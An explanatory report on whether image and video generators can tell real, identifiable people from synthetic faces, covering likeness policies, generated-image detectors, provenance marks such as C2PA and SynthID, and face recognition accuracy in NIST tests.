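# Whether image models can reliably tell real identifiable people from synthetic faces

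## What does an image system have to decide about a face?

Image and video generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture or a clip. Many also accept a reference image, a picture that a user uploads so that the model copies the person in it. The companies that run these services often have a likeness policy, which sets out when users may depict real people and whose consent they need. A common version allows depictions of invented people but forbids depictions of real people without their consent. To enforce it, a service has to determine whether a request concerns a real person or an invented one.

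A user can upload a portrait of a woman to Google's Gemini app and ask for a video of her giving a speech. *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, Google's help page for this feature, explains that users choose "Create video", type a prompt, and add up to five images and one video. It also reminds them to upload only photos they have the right to use. OpenAI required slightly more in Sora, a video app that has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. Under OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), anyone who uploaded a photo of friends or family had to attest that the people in it had consented.

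Either way, the service has the user's word. To check for itself, it would have to decide whether a camera or a model made the portrait, whether the face matches a particular person, and whether that person has agreed to appear in the video. These questions of origin, identity and consent each need different evidence. To check origin, the service can run a generated-image detector, a classifier that estimates whether an image came from a model or a camera. It can also look for a provenance mark, which is signed metadata or an invisible watermark that records how the image was made. To check identity, it needs a second picture to compare with the portrait. To check consent, it needs a statement from the woman herself or from someone authorized to speak for her.

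### Why origin leaves identity open

Whether an image is authentic and whether it shows a recognisable person are separate questions, though public discussion of deepfakes tends to conflate them. Many people had already studied authenticity when the Oxford Internet Institute ran its *Governing the likeness* project from April 2023 to September 2024. Its researchers asked whether a viewer could recognise a specific individual in an image, since a generated image may show a real person or a synthetic one.

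Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Faces of the Future*, define likeness as "the recognisable characteristics of a person that sufficiently distinguishes them from others". For pictures, it is easier to use "likeness" to mean a depiction from which someone can recognise a particular person, however the image was made. One of the paper's examples is the picture of Pope Francis in a puffy designer coat, which a user made with the image generator Midjourney and which went viral in 2023. The table lists it with three other cases. In the last column, a "gallery" is a stored set of known faces with which software compares a new one.

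| Image | What made it | Whose face is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Francis in a puffy coat | A model | A real person whom most viewers can name |
| A portrait from the prompt "a woman of about forty", resembling no one in particular | A model | Nobody's |
| A press photo of a film star | A camera | A real person whom fans, or a gallery of celebrities, can name |
| A snapshot of a private person who is in no gallery | A camera | A real person whom friends can name and no system can |

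A flawless generated-image detector would separate the upper two rows from the lower two. This is useful because a photographed face nearly always belongs to a real person. Knowing that a model made the image is much less informative. If a provider accepted every generated face, a user who wanted a video of a real woman could easily evade the check by generating a still of her on another service and uploading it.

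In February 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, adopted a rule based on how realistic a face looks, not whose it is. According to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026), the operators of its video generator stopped accepting "real-human-like" photos or videos as reference subjects. Read literally, the rule refuses a photorealistic portrait of someone who never existed and accepts a recognisable cartoon of a real person. Refusing the invented portrait is a false block, which means refusing an invented face or a person using their own face with permission.

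Knowing that something is AI-generated does help against some harms. Bariach and colleagues mention the generated audio of Joe Biden's voice that urged New Hampshire voters not to vote, which would have done little damage to listeners who knew it was fake. They contrast it with the sexually explicit generated images of Taylor Swift that spread on X, which harm her even if everyone knows they are fake. A likeness policy has to cover her case too, and an "AI-generated" label does almost nothing to reduce that harm.

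### Identifiable to whom?

Whether a face is identifiable depends on who is looking. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) showed this in *Variability in photos of the same face*. They downloaded 20 photos each of two Dutch celebrities, printed them in greyscale on cards, and asked 20 British undergraduates to sort them into one pile per person, without saying how many people there were. The students made a median of 7.5 piles, with a range from 3 to 16, and none got the right answer. When 20 Dutch volunteers who knew the faces sorted the same photos, their median was 2 piles, and almost all of them made no mistakes. Nearly all the British students' errors were splitting one woman's photos into several piles, and they seldom put the two women in the same pile.

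The experiment was small, with two celebrities and forty viewers, but the gap between the two groups was enormous even though they saw the same pictures. Whether a face is identifiable depends on whether someone knows it or holds a gallery that contains it, so nobody could have determined this from the pixels alone. The video service may be unable to identify the woman in the uploaded portrait, even if her colleagues would recognise her instantly.

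Likeness also comes in degrees. In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues had students rate 480 photos of 40 British celebrities for resemblance on a scale from 1 to 7, with the celebrity's name on the screen. Every celebrity had better and worse likenesses. Better-known celebrities got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.95 between the share of students who knew a celebrity and the average score. The researchers take this to mean that people who have learned a face accept a wider range of pictures as looking like it. Photos that complied with passport rules scored slightly lower than the rest, 3.92 against 4.23, which weakens the case for treating an official photo as the standard for what someone looks like.

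The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a September 2025 ruling about written comments that had reached a third party without their writers' names. Whether such data counts as personal depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the individual, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*.

In a Chinese dispute of November 2026, a short video featured a character who looked and sounded strikingly like the actor Peng Yuchang. His studio alleged unauthorised face blending, a technique that mixes several people's features into one new face. Jiang's *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns* (2026) quotes an intellectual property lawyer, Li Yunkai, who says the test is whether ordinary members of the public can identify the person. Li would look at the comments under a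 video for evidence, but no comments exist yet when an image generator receives a request. The generator may have matching software, but this can miss a likeness that people would recognise. Yang Jinwei of the verification firm RealAI says that some creators keep enough resemblance for viewers to recognise a star while changing details to get past tools that compare images with original photos.

### How software compares two faces

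Matching software uses a neural network to turn each face into a face embedding, a list of numbers (commonly 128 or 512), and compares these lists rather than the pixels. Developers train the network to place images of one person close together. They feed it many photos of many people and adjust it whenever two photos of one person land farther apart than photos of two different people.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

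$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction, and lower scores mean less similar faces. If the score is above the match threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. A stored photo of the woman gives (0.8, 0.6), the uploaded portrait gives (0.6, 0.8), and a third picture gives (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The portrait's similarity to the stored photo is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the third picture's is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. With the threshold at 0.70, only the portrait matches.

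Both decisions could be wrong. If the portrait shows the woman's sister, the match at 0.96 is a false match. If the third picture shows the woman herself, ten years younger and in bad light, rejecting it at 0.60 is a false non-match. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would correctly match that picture, but it would also match any stranger who scores 0.58.

Two rates summarise these errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts as the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that as the threshold rises, false matches fall towards zero and false non-matches climb towards 100%. This is why Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist in charge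 of the tests, says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can state an algorithm's accuracy. A vendor's claim of "99% accurate" means little unless the vendor also states which error it refers to and at what threshold.

The number of faces the software compares also matters. Verification compares a face with one claimed person, while identification searches for it in a gallery. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat verification as a search through a gallery of one. In the general case, which they call the watch list task, the face may belong to nobody in the gallery, so the software must be able to return no name. Each stored face adds another chance of a false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, comparing a stranger with one stored photo almost never produces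 a false match, but comparing her with a gallery of 10,000 other people produces one on average.

Google uses verification when someone reports AI-generated content that shows them. The person takes a selfie, which helps Google confirm that they are the one shown. A portrait uploaded without a name is harder, because the service would have to search its galleries of known faces for a match, and most uploaded faces probably won't be in them.

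### What a match leaves open

Even if an image service can identify the person in a photo, it can't tell from the photo whether that person agreed to its use. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, the developer Xerost describes a planned service that makes short videos of a celebrity artist, under a signed licence from the artist and the artist's agency. Google's system rejected the reference photo before generation started, with a message that it contained "certain prominent individuals". We have only Xerost's word for the licence, but any licence would meet the same difficulty, because a filter can recognise a famous face in a photo but the photo doesn't show whether there is a contract.

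Consent to use a face can also differ between users and change over time, so the same clip may be allowed in one case and forbidden in another. In Sora, people could register their appearance and voice as a "character", choose who could use it and withdraw access at any time. They could also set stricter limits, such as no videos that put them in embarrassing situations.

ByteDance has since added a way to depict real people that requires them to take part. The process is described in *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, part of the documentation for ComfyUI, a tool through which users can run the model. A real person can appear only after a liveness check, which tests that a live person is in front of the camera rather than a picture or a fake video. This step amounts to enrolment, which means registering one's face with a service so that the service can permit, refuse or search for uses of it. Under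 the same process, a later portrait skips the liveness check if it matches the enrolled person, and that comparison is again verification.

### Where a check can sit

A typical text-to-image model learns from a huge number of captioned images how to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. A numerical encoding of the prompt steers each step, and if the user supplies a reference image, that helps steer the process too.

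A provider can intervene at the prompt, the uploaded image or the output. OpenAI does all three, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A language model screens each request before it reaches the image model. A safety monitor, which is a separate model, then checks all the input text and images against policy, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

The prompt, the upload and the output offer different evidence about whether a face belongs to a real person. A prompt containing "Pope Francis" identifies him without any face matching, while a prompt that only describes a famous face gives away less. An uploaded portrait shows a face but often comes without a name. Bariach and colleagues note that a likeness can enter a system during training or later, through an upload. A user who types the pope's name can rely on what the model learned in training, which leaves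 a check on uploads with nothing to examine. A check on the output can examine images from every route, including the rare real stranger's face produced by a prompt for an invented person, but by then the provider has already paid for the computation. None of these checks can establish consent unless the provider keeps a record of it.

The provider has to determine where a face came from only when a user uploads a portrait. A prompt contains no face yet, and the provider knows that its own model made the output.

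## Can software tell a generated face from a photographed one?

A portrait usually reaches an image service with no record of where it came from, so a generated-image detector has to rely on the pixels alone. Developers build these detectors much like other image classifiers, by collecting photographs and generated images, labeling each one, and training a neural network to tell them apart.

### Training a detector

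*Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that LinkedIn used for a time against fake profiles. The researchers collected 120,000 real profile photos from accounts with a long record of ordinary activity, and 105,900 images from ten generators. Five of the generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network is trained to make faces that a second network can't tell from real ones. The other five were diffusion models, which build a picture out of noise. The researchers trained the detector on 30,000 of the real photos and 30,000 generated faces from six of the generators, and kept the other four generators for testing.

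The software first scales each image to 512 by 512 pixels. A network already trained to recognise everyday objects turns the image into a list of numbers, and a few extra layers turn that list into a score from 0 (probably a photograph) to 1 (probably generated). During training, an algorithm compares each score with the correct label and adjusts the extra layers to reduce the error. The researchers then set the cut-off score, above which the detector labels a face as generated, so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of real faces (the false alarm rate). As with a match threshold, raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but lets more generated faces through.

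At that setting, the detector caught 98% of new faces from the six generators it had trained on and 84.5% of faces from the other four. Results varied widely among those four, with the detector catching 99.5% of the faces from a GAN called EG3D but only 19.4% of those from Midjourney. As the researchers point out, adding the missed images to the training set would probably have closed that gap, but the same problem arises with the next new generator.

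The detector learned its own cues for spotting generated faces, and it is hard to work out what they are. It missed every generated picture that contained no face, even those from familiar generators. It also did worse on upside-down faces, catching 77.7% of them. The researchers take both results as signs that it had learned something about the structure of generated faces and not just a noise pattern. The upside-down test is decent evidence for this, but the researchers also give a simpler explanation for the other result. Some of the LinkedIn photos showed no face, while all the generated training images did, so the network may just have learned that faceless pictures are real. Such shortcuts are common. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 36 detectors, mentions earlier detectors that owed their high accuracy to JPEG artefacts in a dataset rather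 than to signs of generation.

### Why the traces fade

A careful viewer can see some signs of a generated face, such as oddly shaped pupils or reflections that differ between the two eyes. Newer generators make fewer of these mistakes, and many detectors rely on statistical traces instead. In an ordinary photograph, the strength of the signal falls off in a regular way from broad shapes to fine texture. Many generators enlarge a small internal version of the picture, which disturbs this pattern. The detector in *SlopeGuard* (2026) uses the slope of this fall-off. It averaged 97.5% accuracy on a standard collection of images from 17 generators and exceeded 90% on all but one. Other detectors run a picture through a diffusion model and measure how closely the model reproduces it, since these models usually reproduce generated images more closely than photographs.

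These traces depend on how an image was made, so a detector trained on them learns the signs of certain generators and tends to treat anything without those signs as a photograph. In *Fleet* (2026), a detector called SAFE caught every image from ProGAN, an early GAN, but only 0.1% of the images from Google's Nano Banana Pro. It accepted 99.8% of real images in both tests, so its false alarm rate did not reveal the failure. Two of the other four detectors caught less than 5% of the Nano Banana Pro images. The remaining two caught about 57% but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real ones.

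Resizing and compression also make generated faces harder to detect, because they destroy the fine detail that holds many of the traces of generation. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression discards texture that people hardly notice. When Aniano Porcile and colleagues saved their test images as JPEGs, the share of generated faces caught fell to 94.3% at a quality setting of 80 and to 88.0% at 60. Shrinking the images reduced detection more, although a detector retrained for 128 by 128 pixels still caught 91.9%. At 32 by 32 pixels, a retrained detector caught only 44.1%. Retraining helps when the developer knows how an image was altered, but a portrait from social media may have passed through several apps, each with its own settings.

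Video detectors also perform worse on new generators and compressed files. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested detectors designed for faces on clips of people from 15 open-source video generation setups. Their scores fell by an average of 27 percentage points on the new generators, and by another 23 under heavy compression. Further training on the new clips recovered the loss but made the detectors worse on older benchmarks.

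### Results on current generators

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested four recent detectors on OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. They shrank, recompressed and slightly blurred 726 real images and 726 generated ones from each model, then ran the detectors on them. The detectors had scored above 90% on two older benchmarks, but their accuracy on this one ranged from 57% to 83%, and one wrongly flagged 80.6% of the real natural-scene images as generated. The researchers then trained their own detector on half of the collection, and it reached 95% to 96% on natural images in the other half. So the newest generators still leave traces that software can detect, at least when it has been trained on their output. However, much of the collection consists of documents and screenshots, so its overall figures may not hold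 for portraits.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *WildAIGC-Bench*, from 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems, including general multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and had no special training for this task. They scored the systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of generated images caught and the share of photographs accepted, so guessing scores 50%. The purpose-built detector that did best on older benchmarks scored 95.0% on those but 60.6% on this one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score overall, 79.2%.

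Deshmukh and colleagues included commercial detection services in their comparison, which used 79 generated or manipulated images and 21 photographs. They chose each image for its difficulty, and included face swaps and photos edited on a phone. The first four rows of the table come from the circulating images, and the other five from this smaller set.

| System | Test images | Generated or edited images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
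|---|---|---|---|
| Ten purpose-built visual detectors, average | 1,238 | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Six multimodal models with forensic training, average | 1,238 | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Eight general multimodal models, average | 1,238 | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,238 | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Neural Defend (commercial) | 100 | 98.7% | 14.3% |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 100 | 83.5% | 9.5% |
| Hive (commercial) | 100 | 30.4% | 0% |
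| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 35.4% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 89.9% | 100% |

Neural Defend did remarkably well on the small set, but 21 photographs are too few to estimate its false alarm rate precisely. A service that wrongly flags 10% of photographs would still make no mistakes on 21 of them about one time in nine. Overall accuracy can also mislead. GLM 5.2, a multimodal model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, called every photograph fake but was still right on 71% of the images, because most of them were fake. Hive generally scored fakes higher than photographs, but it missed most of the fakes at the cut-off used in the test. A different cut-off would probably help, but a provider would have to find it using images like the ones its users upload.

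The general multimodal models beat the purpose-built detectors on circulating images partly because they can draw on knowledge of the world. One flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake because the sign had survived that wildfire. Others relied on the text around the picture. The models' average detection rate fell by almost 45 points on 12 posts when cropping removed both a visible sign of generation, such as a watermark, and a caption describing the claim. A plain portrait of an unknown woman gives the models no caption or famous event to use.

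In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) tested six multimodal models on 350 generated portraits and 50 photographs. Average accuracy ranged from 56.8% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 to 78.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Accuracy also depended heavily on which generator made the portraits. The six models averaged 80.6% on faces from Flux.2 Pro but 50.4%, about chance, on faces from Gemini 3. The generators and the models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and both kinds of model have improved since. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested detection of generated video. The best model not trained specifically for detection was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with a balanced accuracy of about 63% overall and only 54% on clips from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

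None of these numbers predicts how a detector would do on next year's generators. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, treats generalisation as the central problem of detection. Test designers have started to respond with tests such as the NTIRE 2026 detection challenge, which combined images from 42 generators with 36 kinds of alteration.

### Do people do better?

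Human reviewers are an obvious fallback when software is unsure. Farid's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* describes an early study in which 315 people judged a mix of real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN2. They were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who received brief training and feedback after every answer, were right 59.0% of the time.

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, tested whether knowing the person in a picture helps people tell if it is real. They used ChatGPT to make a matching image for each of 100 photos of celebrities, then adjusted colour, contrast and blur by hand until the pairs looked alike. Shown one image at a time with the celebrity's name, 115 people were right 52% of the time, which is about chance. They mostly answered "real". Using a statistical model,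 the researchers estimated a 70% chance of recognising a photograph as real and a 32% chance of recognising a generated image as generated.

Estimated accuracy on real photos rose from 59% for the least familiar celebrities to 79% for the most familiar, but on generated images it fell from 34% to 29%. This fits Jenkins and colleagues' finding that people accept a wide range of pictures of a familiar face. A good generated likeness falls within that range, so a friend or fan is, if anything, slightly easier to fool. When another 127 people saw each image between two photographs labelled as real, they correctly identified 56% of the generated images as generated but became a little more suspicious of the real ones.

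A later experiment had more hopeful results. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed each of 524 people a mix of photographs and faces from one of five generators. Before any training, participants were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, the oldest generator, but between 75% and 82% with OpenAI's GPT-5 and almost 90% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers attribute this to the polished, idealised look of the newer images. That look may also explain much of the difference from the celebrity experiment, because Guo's team used unedited images, while Kramer's team had toned theirs down to match real photos. Anyone trying to fool a reviewer can tone down images in the same way with an ordinary photo editor.

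Short training helped people most when it covered the generator whose images they were about to see. For GPT-5 faces, a video and practice questions about that model raised accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9%, while general training left it almost unchanged. General training lowered accuracy on single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 88.0% to 81.2%. The 342 participants who returned five months later showed no significant decline. But people, like software, seem to learn patterns specific to particular generators, and this knowledge stops being useful when those patterns change.

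### Provenance marks

If an image file has a provenance mark, software can identify the image's origin with much less guesswork. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a provider attaches a statement about the image's origin to the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has tampered with the signed content. Camera makers can sign photographs in the same way, so a C2PA mark can also support the claim that an image came from a camera. However, the statement is stored as metadata separate from the pixels, so a screenshot of the image doesn't include it.

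Google DeepMind's SynthID puts a signal into the pixels themselves. People can't see the signal, but a matching detector can read it, and Google DeepMind designed it to survive cropping and compression. OpenAI now uses both methods for ChatGPT Images 2.5, and acknowledges that there is no single solution to provenance.

General multimodal models don't seem to detect the watermark from the image alone. In a small test by Salamon and colleagues, Gemini did about 10% worse on images with SynthID than on versions in which the researchers had disrupted it. The researchers suggest that the watermark may hide visible flaws, but the extra processing may instead have added new ones. Either way, a service that wants to use SynthID needs the dedicated detector.

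A valid mark from a generator is strong evidence that a model produced the image, because a photograph is very unlikely to acquire one by accident and a forger would need the provider's key to fake the signature. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that the image is not generated. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that marking is voluntary and doesn't cover generators that don't take part or the huge number of unmarked images already online. Security researchers have also found that basic edits can degrade these watermarks and that a determined attacker can remove them.

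Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 uploaded portraits are generated, and 40 of those 100 still carry a readable mark. Checking for marks identifies these 40 with almost no errors. Of the other 960 portraits, 60 are also generated, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a portrait was generated only from 10% to about 6%.

### Photographs edited by a model

If a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks a model to change his clothes, the result is partly photographed and partly generated, since the face comes from a camera and the new clothes from a model. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark with a section on such pictures, explains that they are difficult to classify because most of the original photograph remains and the traces that generation usually leaves across the whole image are often weaker.

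Yu and colleagues found the original photograph for 20 of the edited images they collected. A system passed only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. On 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both. In one pair, someone had erased two parked vehicles from a photo of a storefront to make it look as if a fire hazard had gone, and no system got both versions right.

Nebioglu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that when detectors flag an edited photo, they largely respond to a faint trace that the generation process leaves across the whole picture, including the parts nobody changed. A likeness policy therefore can't treat a detector's result as evidence that a face is synthetic, because a picture correctly flagged as AI-generated may still show a real person's face exactly as the camera recorded it. A valid watermark has the same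 limitation, since ChatGPT Images 2.5 can also edit uploaded photos.

The reverse case, a synthetic face in a real photograph, causes a different kind of error. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited famous pictures such as news photographs and film stills, and in one group they replaced only a public figure's face with a synthetic one. Two pixel-based detectors did little better than chance across the whole benchmark. When asked who was in the pictures with replaced faces, some multimodal models still named the missing person, in up to 72.7% of responses. One model, Kimi K3, often accepted the full photograph as authentic even when it had rejected the new face on its own, apparently because it recognised the scene and inferred the person. A safety monitor built on such a model could therefore report a real politician in a picture that contains a stranger's face. Checking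 the face region alone might avoid this mistake.

### Origin as a rule for uploads

A service might want to accept generated portraits freely but require proof of consent for photographs. The harmful error for such a service is to classify a photograph as generated, because the service would then animate a real person without asking. LinkedIn was worried about the opposite error, in which a generated face passes as real.

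Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 uploaded portraits are generated, and that detection works as well as it did on the circulating images. Gemini 3.8 Flash would label 60 of the generated portraits and about 14 of the 900 photographs as generated. Almost one in five of the portraits accepted under this rule would then be a photograph of a real person. With the average purpose-built detector, which would accept about 104 photographs and 28 generated portraits, the share would be nearly four in five. Real uploads may be easier or harder to classify than these test images, but even a low false alarm rate can let through many photographs when they make up most of the uploads.

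A generated image can show a real person, so a "generated" result is never enough to skip the identity check, even if the detector is perfect. A "photographed" result is more useful because it gives the service a good reason to ask for consent. But the detector will also mislabel many invented faces as "photographed", and refusing those uploads, as ByteDance does with its ban on "real-human-like" uploads, wrongly blocks them.

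Provenance marks could be more useful if providers recorded what went into each image. A mark that leads back to a text prompt with no uploaded photo would be fairly good evidence that the user had asked for an invented character. A mark on an edited photograph would lead back to the original, and the service could ask for consent to use it. Neither record would rule out a resemblance to a real person, because checking for that requires comparing the finished face with pictures of real people.

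## How accurately can a face be matched to a particular person?

A service can use face recognition software to identify the person in a portrait. The best software now makes very few mistakes on good photographs, but the portraits people upload to image generators are often much worse, and some uploaders are trying to get past the software.

### From photo to decision

A recogniser first detects the faces in a picture. It then locates five points on each face, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the face to bring them to standard positions. In *ArcFace*, which introduced a widely used training method, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) cropped each aligned face to 112 by 112 pixels and used a neural network to turn the crop into an embedding of 512 numbers. For a video, they averaged the embeddings of all the frames. The software then computes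 a similarity score between two embeddings and declares a match if the score reaches the match threshold.

Match scores mean little outside the system that produced them. Grother's (2026) talk *Face Recognition* gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair 0.4118, and a 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored it 6803.72. Both are very strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm scored the same photos 2521, but nearly half of all pairs of different people would score that high on its scale, so it failed to match them.

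The more harmful error depends on how the service uses the match. If the service is screening for people who have not agreed to appear, a false match blocks an invented face, and a false non-match lets through an image of one of those people. If it is checking a user's claim to be an enrolled person who has given permission, a false non-match stops someone from using their own face, and a false match lets a stranger use it. A service that does both may want a low match threshold for the first check and a high one for the second.

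### Training with an angular margin

Training that compares photos directly with one another becomes unwieldy, because the number of possible combinations explodes as the collection grows. ArcFace avoids this by giving every person in the training data a "centre", a list of 512 numbers that the training process adjusts along with the network. It compares each photo with these centres and not with other photos. For a single photo, the loss *L*, the number that training tries to make small, is

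$$L = -\log p, \qquad p = \frac{e^{s\cos(\alpha+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\alpha+m)}+\sum_{k}e^{s\cos\beta_k}}$$

Here α is the angle between the photo's embedding and the centre of the person it shows. The sum runs over everyone else in the training data, and β<sub>k</sub> is the photo's angle to the centre of person *k*. The scale *s*, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, makes the formula sensitive to small differences between angles. The margin *m* is 0.5 radians, or about 29°. The fraction *p* works like the probability the network assigns to the right person, and the loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 1. Training averages this loss over a batch of photos.

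Suppose a photo lies 40° from its own person's centre and 50° from the only other centre. Without the margin, the fraction is 0.9996, the loss is almost zero, and training hardly moves the photo. This is enough to sort photos of people in the training data, but it leaves the two people too close together. With the margin, the formula treats the 40° as about 69°, and the fraction falls below one in 50 million. The loss then stays large until the photo is roughly 29° closer to its own centre than to the other one. Because this applies to every photo of a person, those photos end up in a tight cluster. In Deng and colleagues' training run, the typical angle between a photo and its centre shrank from about 90° to about 30°.

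After training, developers throw the centres away and keep only the network. The largest training set built for the paper had 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, but the network can also embed faces of people who weren't in its training data. A provider can therefore add someone to its gallery with one photo and no retraining.

### Results on official photographs

NIST tests face recognition algorithms on photographs that it keeps from their developers. *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, which takes part in the tests, summarises the verification results as of October 19, 2026, with one algorithm from each of 451 developers. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give a fixed false match rate, then measures the false non-match rate. These tests compare only people of the same sex, which makes false matches harder to avoid.

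| Photographs compared | False match rate | False non-match rate, best developer | False non-match rate, median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border photos with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
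| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best software is very accurate on mugshots and visa photos. The lowest error rate rises to more than 3% on photos from unattended kiosk cameras, which often catch people looking down or cut off part of the face. A provider that picks a recogniser because it is cheap or convenient may get much less accurate software. When comparing two border photos, the median developer's software misses about 17 times as many genuine matches as the best.

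Identification needs its own error rates because one search involves many comparisons. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that don't return the right person above the threshold. Chance matches become more common as the gallery grows, so a search needs a much stricter threshold than a single comparison.

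Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* (2023) gives NIST's results from March 2023 at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. The best algorithm missed 0.10% of people when searching for mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million images, and 0.12% in one of 12 million. With 1.6 million images, it missed 0.65% of people in webcam pictures, 4.77% in kiosk photos and 5.89% in profile views. Error rates have probably fallen since then. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people, and made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 version. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

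Suppose an image service checks a million uploads a day against a gallery of 1.6 million images, and 50,000 of the uploads show someone in the gallery. At the 2023 error rates, the service would wrongly block 2,850 of the other 950,000. It would miss about 50 people if the uploads were as clear as mugshots, but almost 2,400 if they resembled kiosk photos. If the service lets through a portrait of a real person who isn't in the gallery, that is a correct result under NIST's definitions, so neither error rate includes it.

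A police force can set the threshold to zero and have an officer look through the most similar faces. An image service can rarely do that, and it would not help much with bad photos. In the 2023 kiosk test, the right person was not ranked first in 3.87% of searches, an error rate only slightly lower than that of the automatic result.

### Outside official photographs

Grother says that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the software is recent and among the best, the gallery contains a photo of the person that isn't too old, and nobody has manipulated the image. The image must also fall within what he calls the capture envelope, the range of poses, lighting, sharpness and so on in which recognition works. A border agency can enforce most of these conditions by retaking the photo, but an image service has to work with whatever the user uploads.

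Algorithms can now match a much wider range of photos to a person. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it using other photos of himself. Algorithms from about 2023 found the portrait even from photos in which his head was turned by 60° or he wore sunglasses. In the 2026 version of the demonstration, a photo in full profile also worked. One photo still didn't bring up his portrait among the first 50 results, and for another, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. A demonstration with one man's face doesn't measure general accuracy, but this one is consistent with the low error rates in NIST's tests with turned heads.

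Ageing has little effect on the accuracy of the best software when the pictures are good. Adults' mugshots taken at least 12 years apart were as easy to match as mugshots in general. Grother still lists long-term ageing among the remaining causes of error, along with children's faces, injuries and very poor image quality. Covering part of the face has a larger effect. In an earlier test, NIST digitally added masks to border photos. Neurotechnology reports that this raised the best false non-match rate (the share of same-person pairs the software missed) from 0.15% to 0.72%, with false matches held at one in a million.

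NIST tested algorithms on a set of press-style photos that was probably its closest match to the pictures people upload. The people in them had made no effort to pose, and some had hair or hands in front of their faces. In March 2023, the best algorithm failed to match 2.93% of pairs of photos of the same person in this set, compared with 0.21% for mugshots at the same false match rate. The set is not among the six that NIST currently reports, so it is hard to say how much accuracy on these photos has improved.

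Grother shows that very small face images, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can score high against photos of strangers. Turning the head also raises both error rates at a given threshold. A recogniser produces an embedding even when a crop is too small or blurred to identify anyone, and these poor embeddings can be close together. A service should therefore check size and sharpness before it compares faces, and treat a failed check as "unknown" instead of "no match".

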